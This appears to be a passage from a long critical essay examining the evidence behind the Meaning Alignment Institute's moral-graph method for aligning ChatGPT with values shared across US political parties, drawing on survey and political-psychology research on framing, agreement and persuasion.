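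In the design post, Edelman and Klingefjord write that developers could maximize legitimacy by counting only the values that people voted for directly. But going further up the gradient might give a model wiser than most users "would vote for themselves". They propose an adjustable setting for how far to go. The further developers go, the weaker the winning card is as evidence of what Republicans and Democrats agreed on, because more of its support comes from people who never compared it with their own value.

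### A Republican, a Democrat and a third card

The evidence for agreement across parties comes from the Meaning Alignment Institute's search for cases where a Republican who chose value A and a Democrat who chose value B both judged value C wiser. The institute reports "many instances" and links to the query and its results, but the report itself gives neither the number found nor the number of cases that could have qualified.

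Each instance needs only one person from each party. If two Republicans who chose A read the story from A to C, two Democrats who chose B read the story from B to C, and each person says yes 70% of the time, the chance that at least one person from each party says yes is 0.91 × 0.91, or about 83%. A search through a large set of votes would therefore find many instances even if people were persuaded entirely by the stories.

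The query does not require A and B to conflict either. The institute says that participants thought it better to help people find mentors or explore their options than to give them a bulleted list of viewpoints, and better still to help them think critically about those viewpoints. A Republican who chose mentors and a Democrat who chose exploring options could both agree that helping people think critically is better. They would have agreed about how a chatbot should help people, which is useful to anyone building one, but they had no partisan dispute to begin with.

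The claim would be much more informative if the institute also ran the same query on two Republicans, on two Democrats, and on participants split by birth month. If cross-party instances are about as common as the others, party made little difference to these votes. That would support the designers, provided the reversed stories had failed. The institute should also count the stories that most Republicans accepted and most Democrats rejected, or vice versa, because a search for agreement cannot find them.

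Polis and Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, use "bridging" formulas that favor items supported by groups that usually disagree. The institute says its moral graph bridges such groups without needing a formula. But its rules test for agreement among all voters on a story, and each story has so few votes that one party could easily supply most of them. Reporting each party's yes rate for every edge would be a simple fix.

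### What the winning cards reward

Klingefjord and colleagues interpret the success of "Informed Autonomy" as a sign of expertise rising to the top. They used a prompt to find 60 interviews in which participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. These interviews produced 20 distinct values, and "Informed Autonomy" was the most common, at 22%, or about 13 interviews. As the team added more edges to the calculation, "Informed Autonomy" rose in the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in the ranking by direct votes.

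People who have faced this decision may well know something that others miss, and a method that could find such knowledge without choosing experts in advance would be valuable. But the comparison lacks a control, because Klingefjord and colleagues do not report how often people without this experience gave the same value. If 22% of them did too, the card reflects a generally popular value rather than expertise. The participant in the published interview also seems to qualify as an expert, but their card, "Religious Adherence", lost. Klingefjord and colleagues write in their abstract that expert values often rise to the top, but they present evidence about only one card in one scenario.

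Another possibility is that "autonomy" is a word associated with one political side. In the team's table of abortion slogans, affirming the girl's autonomy appears in the left-wing row. An example from *EVALUESTEER* (2025), a test of whether AI systems that score replies can adapt to a user's values, also supports this. A language model had to predict which of two replies about abortion a user would prefer. It linked autonomy and personal agency to the reply that stressed individual choice, and religious and traditional values to the reply that stressed the sanctity of life. This is weak evidence about how voters understood the card, because it is only one model's reasoning about two deliberately opposed replies.

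The word "informed" in the card's title may mean different things to people on each side of the abortion debate. Opponents of abortion in many US states have passed laws that require doctors to tell women about fetal development before an abortion, and they defend these laws as informed consent. One voter could read the title and think of the fetus's heartbeat, while another thinks of a clinic's phone number. The card may therefore have united people by balancing their concerns, or by letting each side decide what information the title meant.

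Balanced wording can be popular without reducing the conflict it addresses. Hawkins (2019), in *Speaking to Core Beliefs*, tested ten messages about immigration for More in Common, an organization that studies political division. The three messages designed to balance competing values ranked highest, with support across race and gender. The top message opened with the claim that America can be both strong and compassionate. Yet the statements the most committed conservatives liked best were those progressive activists liked least, and vice versa. People could endorse both strength and compassion and still disagree about how many immigrants to admit.

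Under "Faith-anchored personal growth", which beat "Religious Adherence", ChatGPT should consider a person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience. Many believers would welcome the mention of conscience, but many churches also teach that scripture or church authority should correct a mistaken conscience, and the card's emphasis on the personal makes that harder to express. Klingefjord and colleagues regard it as a strength that winning values tend to be less ideological than the ones they beat. But a card that makes fewer demands on people will usually look more comprehensive, because it excludes less. If so, cards that express definite commitments will tend to lose, whatever their merits.

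In the published examples, participants preferred curiosity to discipline, personal conscience to adherence, and thinking critically to finding a mentor. All three choices favor a person's own judgment over outside guidance. Another result only partly fits this pattern, since participants preferred helping a confused person engage with their confusion to letting them follow their intuition. The preferred values perhaps share an emphasis on reflection more than on independence, and people in many countries associate reflection with wisdom.

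The examples may not be typical of all 100 edges. Coders who don't know the results could check by marking whether each proposed story, including those voters rejected, moves toward a person's own judgment, toward outside guidance, or neither. The pattern began with GPT-4 if it mostly proposed moves toward the person's own judgment, and with the voters if it proposed both kinds equally and they preferred one.

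### Cards that suit every scenario

The near tie between cards from other scenarios (38.3%) and cards from a participant's own scenario (38.2%) could mean, as Klingefjord and colleagues believe, that values generalize. Good advice often applies to more than one situation. A doctor needs to be patient with frightened people whatever their illness, and a card about helping someone think through their confusion could suit both the girl and the parent.

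But a card can also fit every scenario because it is vague. Participants would presumably choose a principle like "The AI should always do the right thing" about equally often in every scenario, so a tie doesn't show whether a value generalizes or is merely vague.

The way the software picked cards also made a tie more likely. It took the 12 cards with the most votes per viewing and the 12 newest, ranked them by similarity to the participant's own card, and showed the top six. Someone in the abortion scenario saw a card about homework only if it resembled what they had already said about abortion. Many of the cards shown had also already proved popular. The tie therefore applies to a favorable selection, and randomly chosen cards might have done much worse outside their own scenarios.

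Researchers could test whether the cards are vague by asking several people to write a reply to the girl, each following a different card, and then asking other people to match the replies to the cards. If "Informed Autonomy" gives specific guidance, readers should match its reply correctly much more often than by chance. The original vote could also include a few deliberately vague cards about being thoughtful and supportive. If participants chose those 38% of the time as well, the tie would be better evidence of how easy the cards are to like than of how well values carry over.

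## What participants said about the process

About nine in ten participants said the process represented them well, and Republicans were at least as satisfied as Democrats on most questions. If the interviews had replaced people's convictions with talk about growth and feelings, many participants should have noticed and complained, but few did. This is the best evidence MGE's designers have, though its strength depends on what the team asked.

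After the votes, participants answered a short survey on a scale of 1 to 5, and Klingefjord and colleagues count 4 or 5 as agreement. The team also checked separately whether merged cards suited the people who received them and whether each value had ended up in a fair place.

| Share who agreed | What they agreed with |
|---|---|
| 89.1% | The process represented them well |
| 95% | Their card, after the software had merged it with similar ones, represented them well |
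| 89% | Their value had a fair position in the moral graph |
| About 71% | The process clarified their thinking |
| 75.2% | They gained respect for the other participants |
| 70.3% | They learned something about other people's values |

The 89.1% figure seems to come from the question "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care about?" This covers both a participant's own card and the cards they voted for, so someone who disliked their own card but later found a better one could still answer yes. A yes also means only that the cards express something the person cares about. An opponent of abortion whose card is about finding the girl a mentor can truthfully answer yes because she cares about mentors, even if she cares more about the fetus.

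The figure for respect has a similar problem. In its 2023 summary, the Meaning Alignment Institute says that 75% gained substantial respect "for those across the political divide". But the survey asked about respect for other participants, and nothing on a values card identifies its author's party. A Democrat who admired a card about mentors couldn't know whether a Republican had written it. (Respect can also grow without any agreement, as other experiments have found.)

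### Republicans liked it more

According to the Meaning Alignment Institute, Republicans endorsed the values they submitted and voted for even more strongly than Democrats did. They were also more likely to find the process clarifying and more willing to trust it to create a wise version of ChatGPT. Democrats gained more respect for other participants.

This result is hard for the critics to explain. If therapeutic vocabulary comes more naturally to liberals, and conservatives have to translate their views into it, Republicans should have felt less well represented. Some meaning may still have been lost in translation, but the result suggests that most Republicans who lost something didn't mind.

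Republicans may have expected worse. A conservative Christian who thinks ChatGPT is liberal and preachy might be pleasantly surprised when a chatbot thanks them for sharing their faith and asks to hear more. The figures also cover all three scenarios, and a Republican who talked about homework had little at stake. Comparing the parties within the abortion scenario would be more informative, and the institute released data on participants' experience that might allow it.

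The institute also says people endorsed the cards as representing what they care about "even more than their prior responses". This would help the designers even more if participants compared their opening message with the card and preferred the card, because it would then be much harder to argue that the interview lost something they cared about. But the institute gives no figure for this and does not explain how it asked.

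### Four versions of one percentage

The designers have described the 89% who thought their value's position was fair in four ways.

| Source | What 89% are said to have agreed with |
|---|---|
| 2024 paper, abstract | The final moral graph was fair, even if their value wasn't voted wisest |
| 2024 paper, main text | Their own value had a fair position in the graph |
| 2024 paper, appendix on ideology | The winning value belonged ahead of their own |
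| 2025 paper | Both the process and the output were fair, even if their value did not win |

Only the main text describes the question participants were asked. Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants their own value beside two neighbors in the graph, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and asked whether the participant's value had ended up in a fair position. That question supports only the main text's wording.

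The abstract overstates the finding because participants judged the position of one card among three, while the whole graph had 85 cards. The 2025 version by Edelman and colleagues also includes the process, though the question put to participants did not mention it.

The appendix departs furthest from the question when it concludes that most people who began with an ideological reply were impressed by the winning value in their part of the graph. The neighbor a participant saw need not have been the winner, and the 89% covers participants in general. The participant who wrote "Religious Adherence" could also accept its position as a fair record of the votes while thinking the voters were wrong about God. Participants also saw a card ranked below their own, which probably helped them accept their own card's position.

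The difference matters because Klingefjord and colleagues rely on the stronger reading. They write that participants "retroactively endorsed" values that others considered wiser than theirs, and infer that people could check the moral reasoning of an AI system wiser than themselves. To support this, they would need to ask participants directly whether the other value is wiser than their own and whether ChatGPT should follow it instead.

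### People who began with slogans

Klingefjord and colleagues found no correlation between how ideological participants' opening replies were and how well participants thought the values expressed what they cared about. The team used a prompt to rate each reply from 1 to 5 for ideology, sorted the replies into not ideological, slightly ideological and very ideological, and compared the groups. Critics would expect people with strong political views to feel worst represented, since the interview changes most of what they say. The team had thought a highly ideological person might find the process dishonest, as if it were trying to convert them, but this did not happen.

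The rating is broader than the designers' own definition of ideology. The prompt counts attempts to persuade the reader and slogans that ignore the specifics of the question, but it also counts strong judgments about other people's lives. Almost any definite answer to the girl involves such a judgment.

The test compared people who gave blunt moral verdicts with people who gave milder answers. This comparison is still useful because blunt verdicts tend to disappear from the cards. If the people who gave them felt as well represented as everyone else, the critics have to explain why.

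One explanation is that the test could have missed a difference. When about nine in ten people answer 4 or 5, there is little room for any group to stand out. The number of very ideological replies matters too. Suppose there were 30 among the 500, and answers within each group had a standard deviation of 0.8 (both numbers are invented). The standard error of the difference between the very ideological group and everyone else would be

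√(0.8²/30 + 0.8²/470) ≈ 0.15

A standard significance test would then miss a real gap of 0.3 points about half the time. It would probably have detected a very large gap, so the result still counts against the idea that ideological participants left feeling cheated.

The scores can't show that the cards included participants' claims. The participant in the published interview approved a card for use "only with fellow Christians", and a 5 from that person would have looked the same as a 5 from anyone else.

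### The comparison with Polis

High satisfaction means more if people are less satisfied with other methods. The team's two Polis studies, which used representative samples of 300 Americans, provide a comparison. They imitated Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public vote on short statements that become principles for training a model.

One study repeated an earlier exercise by that method's developers, using the prompt "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" and the developers' first 25 starting statements. The other study asked how ChatGPT should respond to the girl considering an abortion, and used the first 25 chat replies from the MGE trial as its starting statements. Klingefjord and colleagues report that MGE scored higher on every relevant question.

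MGE differs from Polis in much more than its definition of a value. In MGE, an attentive chatbot thanked each participant, asked about their life, and turned what they said into a card with a title, whereas nobody replies to what people write on Polis. People would enjoy 15 minutes of that conversation even if the card were about rules. One participant called reflecting on their own values "a most rewarding experience", which is praise for the conversation more than for the graph.

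People may also value a result more when they have worked on it. *The IKEA Effect* (Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely, 2012) found that people offered 63% more for a plain storage box they had assembled themselves than others offered for an identical preassembled box. MGE participants helped make their cards, and may have valued them partly for that reason.

The abortion study also gave Polis participants less polished statements. They voted on people's opening replies, while MGE participants read cards that a language model had worded to appeal across ideologies. It is easier to respect someone who wants the girl to have wise mentors than someone who calls her a murderer, even if the same person holds both views. The designers could reasonably answer that the cards are meant to make respect easier. But then the comparison shows that people prefer reading the cards, not whether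 the cards represent the people whose values they describe.

A better comparison would keep the chatbot and change only its questions. It could spend the same 15 minutes asking what ChatGPT should tell the girl and why, then write a card that keeps the participant's verdict. If people felt just as well represented by that card, the attention they received would explain the feeling. If they still preferred the values card, that would be good evidence for the designers' definition of a value.

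### What approval can hide

People can sincerely approve a wrong description of their views. The psychologists Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg showed this in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They gave 160 people in Sweden a paper survey with 12 moral statements, either general principles or positions on issues then in the news, and asked how much they agreed with each.

The survey was designed to reverse some statements after participants had rated them. When participants turned the page, a strip of paper carrying those statements stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed versions with the opposite meaning. The ratings stayed where they were, so someone who had agreed that an action was permissible now appeared to have agreed that it was forbidden. The experimenters then asked participants to read some of their answers aloud and explain them. Of the participants,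 69% accepted at least one of two reversed statements, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Hall and his colleagues call this choice blindness.

Their follow-up, *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), is closer to MGE because it summarized participants' answers. During a Swedish election campaign, they secretly altered people's answers on issues that divided the left and right coalitions, then combined the answers into an overall score. Participants noticed no more than 22% of the altered answers, and 92% accepted a score that put them in the wrong political camp.

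Nobody in the MGE trial played a trick like this, and omitting a claim from a card is a milder error than reversing it. But an omission may be even harder to notice than a reversal, because everything on an incomplete card can still be true.

However, people in the 2012 experiment were more likely to notice that a statement had been reversed if they felt strongly about it. Committed opponents and defenders of abortion may therefore be the least likely to approve an inaccurate card by accident, and the participant in the published interview did object.

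People can also approve of a description because it would suit almost anybody. *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949) describes how the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and, a week later, handed each of them what he said was an individual profile. All the profiles were identical, and he had taken most of the text from an astrology book. It told students, among other things, that they tended to be critical of themselves and took pride in thinking independently. On average, they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5.

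Some values cards have a similar appeal. Few people would deny caring about making informed choices or growing through their faith, if they have one. The designers can reply that most cards came out of a long conversation, whereas Forer ignored his students' answers. They can add that a list of attentional policies is more specific than a horoscope, and that participants could edit it.

The votes partly support what participants said. They marked only about 38% of other people's cards as wise for their scenario, so they didn't approve whatever they saw. But they were choosing among six cards, whereas each participant saw their own card alone, with a chatbot explaining that it was based on what they had said. Forer's students were in much the same position as participants seeing their own card.

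The ability to edit helps only if people notice what is missing and the chatbot makes the change. In the published interview, the chatbot sometimes did not. Klingefjord and colleagues do not report how many participants changed their cards or what they changed.

The 95% approval for merged cards could mean that the software was good at recognizing when two people shared a value, or that people accept any sensible card a chatbot presents as theirs. To find out, the team could give some participants a randomly chosen card from the same scenario, ask how well it represents them, and tell them afterward that it was chosen at random. If approval fell to 40%, the 95% would be good evidence that the matching worked, but if approval stayed near 80%, it would be weak evidence.

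### What the team did not ask

The published questions do not cover the critics' main concern, which is whether the card left out something the participant would fight for. People who say their values express what they care about might also say that the card left out something like this. Someone could care about the girl's conscience, approve a card about it, and still spend every weekend campaigning to ban or protect abortion.

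Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask whether people thought the team had consulted an appropriate group. They also acknowledge that they collected opinions only about the graph, not about how a model trained on it behaves. Participants said they would trust the process to produce a wiser ChatGPT, but they had no such model to try.

The Meaning Alignment Institute is especially proud that participants expected their contributions to count, and contrasts them with voters who think their votes don't matter. That expectation may be too hopeful, because if a model follows only the highest-ranked card for each context, most of the 85 cards will never guide a reply directly. The participant who wrote the "Religious Adherence" card would have contributed mainly by giving some weight to a card about personal conscience.

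OpenAI used a more demanding check in CoVal, a project that collects the criteria people use to judge AI responses in value-sensitive conversations. OpenAI scored responses by those criteria and tested whether the scores predicted how people ranked the responses. It found that they did, including for rankings it had not used to build the scores.

A similar test would suit MGE well. Participants could rank several replies to the girl, some encouraging her to keep the baby and others explaining how to find a clinic. Researchers would then try to predict each person's ranking, once from their opening message alone and once from their card alone. Predictions from the card should be more accurate if slogans hide what people care about, and less accurate if the card leaves out the part that matters.

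### The model that came later

The designers later trained a model, but on different material. In *Wise AI*, the team's funding proposal on Manifund, Klingefjord proposed to generate synthetic data based on the same theories of moral learning, train a model on it, evaluate the model with crowd workers and write an academic paper. The project's final report on Manifund gives no results. It says that funding came from other sources and refers readers to the institute's newsletter.

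In December 2024, the Meaning Alignment Institute presented WiseLLama-8B, a version of a small open model from Meta. To make the training data, the team asked a stronger language model what situation a user was in and what it would be wise to attend to, then had it write a reply based on those considerations. The model's download page, *WiseLLama-8B*, describes the training conversations as synthetic and says there is no accompanying paper. The model therefore uses MGE's idea of a value, but its training data did not come from the graph the 500 participants made.

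The institute recruited 78 crowd workers to judge replies to questions the model had not seen. It reports that the model lectured users less about morality and tried to help without being lenient toward harmful requests. It also reports that people found the model's replies more interesting and novel. The institute calls these findings suggestive and "by no means conclusive". They offer some evidence that people like a model that reasons from attentional policies, but they can't show whether Republicans and Democrats would like a model that follows the values they voted for.

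The model's faults may be more informative than its ratings. The institute says its method generates values that focus too much on introspection and "coaching" the user, and overuses phrases such as "I hear you". There were no participants, so this therapeutic vocabulary came from the language model itself or from how the team prompted it to name wise considerations. GPT-4 may also have introduced such vocabulary when it wrote the cards in 2023, although the prompts and the task were different. The institute thinks better prompts or filtering could fix the problem.

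In 2024, Klingefjord and colleagues were training a model on a larger moral graph, but they do not appear to have published any user test of it. *Model Integrity and Character*, a February 2026 post from the Meaning Alignment Institute, reports no new user test. It identifies verifying that a model acts consistently on its values as an open research question.

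## What other research shows about question wording and agreement

Nobody appears to have repeated the MGE trial with different questions, but since the 1950s political scientists and psychologists have studied how wording affects agreement. They have found that people who share a principle often disagree about how to apply it, which supports MGE's critics. They have also found that people who disagree about principles can judge particular cases in much the same way, which supports Edelman and Klingefjord.

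### Shared principles, disputed cases

Many political theorists of the 1950s believed that a democracy needs nearly everyone to accept its basic principles. To test this, Prothro and Grigg (1960), in *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, interviewed 1% of the registered voters in two university towns, Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. They read out five general statements, including one that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy. Between 94.7% and 98.0% of voters agreed with each one.

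They also asked about ten applications of these principles. For example, if every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy, then people who pay no tax should be able to vote in a city referendum on spending, but most voters in both towns disagreed that they should. None of the ten applications reached 90% agreement, and on six of them opinion in both towns was closer to an even split than to unanimity. One of the six was whether a Communist should be free to make a speech in favor of communism.

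Prothro and Grigg infer that people who would silence a Communist were reacting to communism, not opposing free speech in general. The principle of free speech didn't specify when speech should give way to something else, so voters decided that for themselves. An MGE card about respecting the girl's conscience likewise leaves people to decide when her conscience should give way.

The parallel with MGE is imperfect, because party made almost no difference to the answers in 1960. Education made the most. People can therefore disagree about applications without dividing along party lines, and MGE's claim is about parties. Answers to specific questions can also be a poor guide to what people do. In Tallahassee, 42% said a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor, yet a Black candidate had campaigned there a few months earlier and white residents had made no effort to stop it. (The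 study has its critics. Femia (1979), in *Elites, Participation, and the Democratic Creed*, questioned both its theory and its evidence.)

Researchers have since found a similar gap on race, between support for a principle and support for enforcing it. In *Racial Attitudes in America* (1997), the sociologist Howard Schuman and his colleagues reported that 96% of white Americans thought Black and white children should go to the same schools, up from 32% in 1942. Well under half wanted the federal government to enforce this. Some of the others may have disliked federal power more than integration, and scholars still disagree about how many. Whatever their reasons, the near-unanimous support for integrated schools would have been a poor predictor of a vote on federal enforcement.

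A single clause can greatly change how people answer a specific question. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault, in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004), asked Americans whether a hate group should be allowed to hold a rally. When the question began with the importance of free speech, 85% said yes, but when it began with the risk of violence, only 45% did. Most people presumably care about both. When the question mentioned both, people's answers followed their own values more closely. A survey about ChatGPT's reply to the girl could skew answers in the same way if it mentioned only her freedom or only the fetus.

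But specific questions can also reveal agreement. In *The Political Beliefs of Americans* (1967), Lloyd Free and Hadley Cantril classed half of Americans as conservative on general questions about government, but nearly two-thirds as liberal on particular programs. Many people who disliked big government wanted it to keep spending on schools and housing. Edelman and Klingefjord could fairly cite this as a case of slogans hiding agreement. But Free and Cantril found the agreement by asking about policies, which MGE filters out.

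### Shared words, different meanings

People may also endorse the same value because they understand the word differently. Kraft and Klemmensen (2023), in *Lexical Ambiguity in Political Rhetoric*, looked for this in speeches by American and British politicians. They collected sentences containing words from a dictionary of moral terms, such as words for fairness or loyalty, and removed the moral word. They then converted the rest of each sentence into a vector, a list of 100 numbers that represents roughly what the sentence is about, and compared the vectors by their cosine similarity:

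similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

A score of 1 means two moral words appear in the same kind of context, and 0 means their contexts have nothing in common.

Kraft and Klemmensen found that liberal and conservative politicians use similar moral words in systematically different contexts. The difference was larger for loyalty in the United States and for fairness in Britain. It was also larger when politicians spoke to their own supporters than when they addressed the whole country.

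People can use a word in different contexts and still mean the same thing by it. If one senator calls low wages unfair and another calls high taxes unfair, both could mean that workers deserve what they earn. The study covers politicians, who have reasons to be vague that voters lack. Kraft and Klemmensen argue that ambiguity helps a speaker whose audience has mixed moral views, because a clear moral signal would put some listeners off. GPT-4 was in a similar position when it wrote values cards, since its instructions were to help people with different ideologies embrace the same card.

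Some advocates deliberately choose which meaning of a value to use. The FrameWorks Institute's *Claiming Contested Values* (2026) describes research on how to use fairness, freedom and stability to build support for progressive policies. The institute tried out phrases such as "Fair Opportunities", "Fair Outcomes" and "Freedom from Domination" in 45 two-hour interviews, then ran three survey experiments with 9,549 American adults. In one experiment, people who read about an unfair distribution of power in the economy scored 71.89 out of 100 on belief that the economy is a designed system, compared with 66.93 for people who read nothing. Because the comparison group read no message, the difference of about five points could come from the argument about the economy as easily as from the word "unfair". The project does show that professional persuaders expect people who all favor fairness to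 disagree about what is fair.

### Shared judgments, disputed principles

*Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations* (Blumenau and Lauderdale, 2023) provides the evidence in this literature that best supports MGE's designers. It tests the theory behind the 2009 finding by Graham, Haidt and Nosek that liberals stress harm and fairness while conservatives also stress loyalty, authority and purity. Researchers usually measure this with a questionnaire of general statements. For example, people rate how relevant it is to their moral judgments whether someone showed a lack of respect for authority. Blumenau and Lauderdale suspected that people asked to theorize about their own morality pick the principles that best justify their politics.

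In the first experiment, the polling company YouGov showed 1,598 people in Britain and 2,375 in the United States pairs of short descriptions of bad behavior, drawn from a set of 74. One pair described a man who lies about how many days he has taken off work and a man who leaves his dog out in the rain as punishment. Participants said which was more wrong, or that the two were about the same. In the second experiment, 2,321 Americans compared pairs of statements from the usual questionnaire.

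Blumenau and Lauderdale gave each act a severity score *α*. Leaving ties aside, their model is

log [*P*(*j* is worse than *k*) / *P*(*k* is worse than *j*)] = *α*_*j* − *α*_*k*

so if two acts differ by one point, people pick the more severe one about 73% of the time. They then estimated how closely the scores of different political groups correlate.

| Groups compared | Concrete wrongs | Abstract statements |
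|---|---|---|
| US, liberals and conservatives | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| US, strongly liberal and strongly conservative | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| UK, left and right | 0.94 | Not tested |
| UK, strongly left and strongly right | 0.61 | Not tested |

The estimates for abstract statements are imprecise because the questionnaire has only 30 items, but the contrast with concrete wrongs is still striking. Biden and Trump voters ranked the concrete wrongs almost identically (correlation 0.95). Liberals also objected to degrading but harmless acts about as much as conservatives did, although they tend to say that purity matters little to them. This weakens the argument that MGE disadvantages conservatives more than liberals by leaving purity off the cards, because liberals may be losing something too.

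Blumenau and Lauderdale conclude that much of the apparent moral conflict between left and right may come from how people talk about morality. However, they deliberately kept overtly political subjects out of their descriptions, and they say that a purity example about abortion might have produced very large political differences.

A high correlation also leaves room for such differences, because two groups can agree about nearly every act and still disagree strongly about one. Suppose abortion were added as a 75th act, and liberals rated its severity two standard deviations below the average while conservatives rated it two above. If the other 74 acts kept their correlation of 0.91, the overall correlation would still be about 0.81.

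Abstraction alone therefore cannot explain both this result and Prothro and Grigg's. Voters in 1960 accepted abstract principles one at a time, without having to give anything up, and divided over applications that involved hated groups or a loss of power. Blumenau and Lauderdale's participants disagreed when they compared abstract principles with each other, but agreed about wrongs that no party defends. People seem to divide when they compare values that they rank according to their politics, or when a case is politically contested.

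The trial's abortion scenario is concrete because it concerns a particular girl, but almost everyone who reads it knows which side they are on. The interview also asks people to reflect on what guides their choices, and Blumenau and Lauderdale think such reflection makes answers more partisan. Perhaps asking for a personal story counteracts this by keeping people focused on something they did. The wording of the cards could also have removed partisan differences that people had already expressed.

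### Does explaining a view moderate it?

If people have not thought through their political views, careful questioning might bring them closer together. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) asked 198 Americans about six policies, including a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. Participants rated how well they understood each policy, then tried to explain step by step how two of them would work. Their average rating of their understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale.

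Their positions also became slightly more moderate. Fernbach and colleagues measured extremity as the distance from the middle of the scale, from 0 to 3. Among the 87 people who gave their positions both before and after explaining, extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. A second experiment, with 112 people in the analysis, compared explaining with listing reasons for a position, and only explaining made views more moderate.

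Later studies have not reproduced this well-known result. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the second experiment with 306 people and then with 405, and ran a version of a third experiment with 343. Participants again felt they understood less after trying to explain the policies, but their positions did not become more moderate. Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, studied 5,139 people in Hong Kong and found that those who put their understanding of a policy into words held more extreme positions.

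An MGE interview is closer to listing reasons than to explaining a mechanism, since the chatbot never asks how an abortion ban would work. This matters because Crawford and Ruscio also confirmed earlier findings that people who justify a belief come to hold it more strongly. The chatbot may avoid this effect by asking about the person's experience instead of the belief, but then the person still holds the belief when the interview ends.

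*Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?* (Blumenau, 2025) is a larger test of whether asking people for their reasons changes their answers. The survey covered 4,448 people in Britain and six issues, including the top rate of income tax and transgender rights. Half the participants had to write down as many reasons as possible before choosing a position. They typically spent 69 seconds on each issue before choosing, while the others spent six.

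Giving reasons did not bring people's positions closer together. Blumenau measured polarization as the average distance between people's answers and the mean answer. Polarization in the two groups differed by 0.000 in the first sample and 0.024 in the second, and neither difference was reliably distinguishable from zero. Giving reasons also did not make people's answers more stable over the following months.

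Blumenau's experiment is evidence that the survey answers about faith and science would not converge if pollsters asked people to explain them. People's reasons could still overlap, as Edelman and Klingefjord suspect, without changing anyone's answer. But Blumenau's participants wrote alone and didn't read anyone else's reasons, whereas MGE participants also read other people's cards. So the experiment is stronger evidence against an effect from private reflection alone than against an effect from the full MGE procedure.

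Questioning can change people's views if it misleads them about what they said. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, secretly altered some of 140 participants' answers on political issues. Participants corrected only about half the alterations. Their later answers shifted toward the false ones, and the shift was still measurable a week later. The shift was larger among people who had been asked to argue for the position they supposedly held.

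People who accept a chatbot's summary of their values, as the participant in the published MGE interview did, might likewise come to believe it, even if nobody meant to deceive them. A follow-up interview a month later would not be enough to show that MGE had uncovered an existing value, because a value the chatbot introduced could last that long too.

### Respect without agreement

Personal stories have done better than explanations, though at a different task, earning a political opponent's respect. Kubin, Puryear and colleagues (2021) ran 15 studies on this, reported in *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts*. When they asked 251 people what would make them respect an opposing opinion, 56% said facts and 21% said personal experience, but in practice personal experience worked better.

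In one study, 177 participants read about people who disagreed with them on taxes, coal or guns. Some opponents gave facts, while others described an experience, such as losing a job because of new coal regulations. Participants respected those who described experiences more, by about 0.38 standard deviations, and thought them more rational. The result was similar when a researcher posing as a passerby argued about guns with 153 people in North Carolina. Experiences of harm earned the most respect, while experiences unrelated to the issue earned no more respect than facts.

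Kubin and colleagues did not test whether anyone changed their mind. They "leave aside the question of persuasion" and point out that people can respect someone without agreeing with them. Their studies therefore support MGE participants' reports of gaining respect for others, but not the claim that the parties converged.

They also suggest that MGE could help people respect their opponents without hiding anyone's position. Kubin's participants knew where their opponents stood. The pregnancy scare in the published MGE interview is the sort of story that earns respect. If the card had kept that story and the participant's opposition to abortion, a supporter of abortion rights might have respected the participant more while still voting against the card.

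The evidence on abortion itself is thinner. Kubin and colleagues analyzed 300,978 comments on 194 YouTube videos about it and found a more positive tone under videos that told personal stories. But people choose which videos to watch, and someone who clicks on a stranger's account of her abortion may already be sympathetic. Personal stories can also be combined with facts. Kubin, Gray and von Sikorski's follow-up, *Reducing Political Dehumanization by Pairing Facts With Personal Experiences*, reports four studies in two countries in which doing so made people more tolerant of opponents on guns and climate policy.

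### Fitting the argument to the listener

Moral reframing aims to change people's positions on a policy by defending it with values they already hold, without changing the policy itself. In the best-known example, from 2013, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer presented environmental protection as a matter of purity, using images of filth and pollution, and conservatives supported it about as much as liberals did.

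The technique has also changed views on abortion. In *Moral reframing accuracy is enhanced through an educational intervention*, Selterman, Welker and Duong (2025) describe a 2022 field experiment by Joshua Kalla and his colleagues. Canvassers asked people at their doors about their values and listened for a particular moral concern. They then gave either a standard argument for abortion rights or one that fitted the concern they had heard. People who heard the tailored argument became more supportive. Selterman and colleagues note that in such studies the gap between liberals and conservatives usually shrinks but doesn't disappear.

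Moral reframing doesn't always work. *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing* (Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, 2024) lists several studies that found little or no effect, and one in which only appeals to traditionally conservative values succeeded. Not everyone is comfortable using it, either. In the paper's own study, 249 American liberals were asked to choose a message that would persuade conservatives to protect the environment. Of these, 73% chose the one built on conservative values, but participants as a whole felt more true to themselves with the liberal message.

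In newer work, Selterman and colleagues tested an online course that teaches students about other people's moral concerns. Students who had taken the course were better at recognizing reframed arguments than students still waiting to take it. Two of the three authors work for the institute that makes the course. The study measured how well students understood their opponents, and students can understand opponents better without moving closer to their views.

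Moral reframing and MGE both look for wording that people on the other side can accept, but reframing can leave people without a shared reason, and MGE can leave them without a shared position. After a reframed conversation, a conservative may support a clean-water law because pollution is disgusting, and a liberal because it makes poor children sick. Sunstein admired this kind of practical agreement, which can be enough to pass a law. A moral graph would record their reasons as two different cards and might miss the agreement. MGE participants who endorse the same card about conscience share a reason but may vote on opposite sides. If Edelman wants shared values to lead to shared outcomes, he needs evidence that they do so better than a well-chosen argument does.

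### Curiosity or good manners

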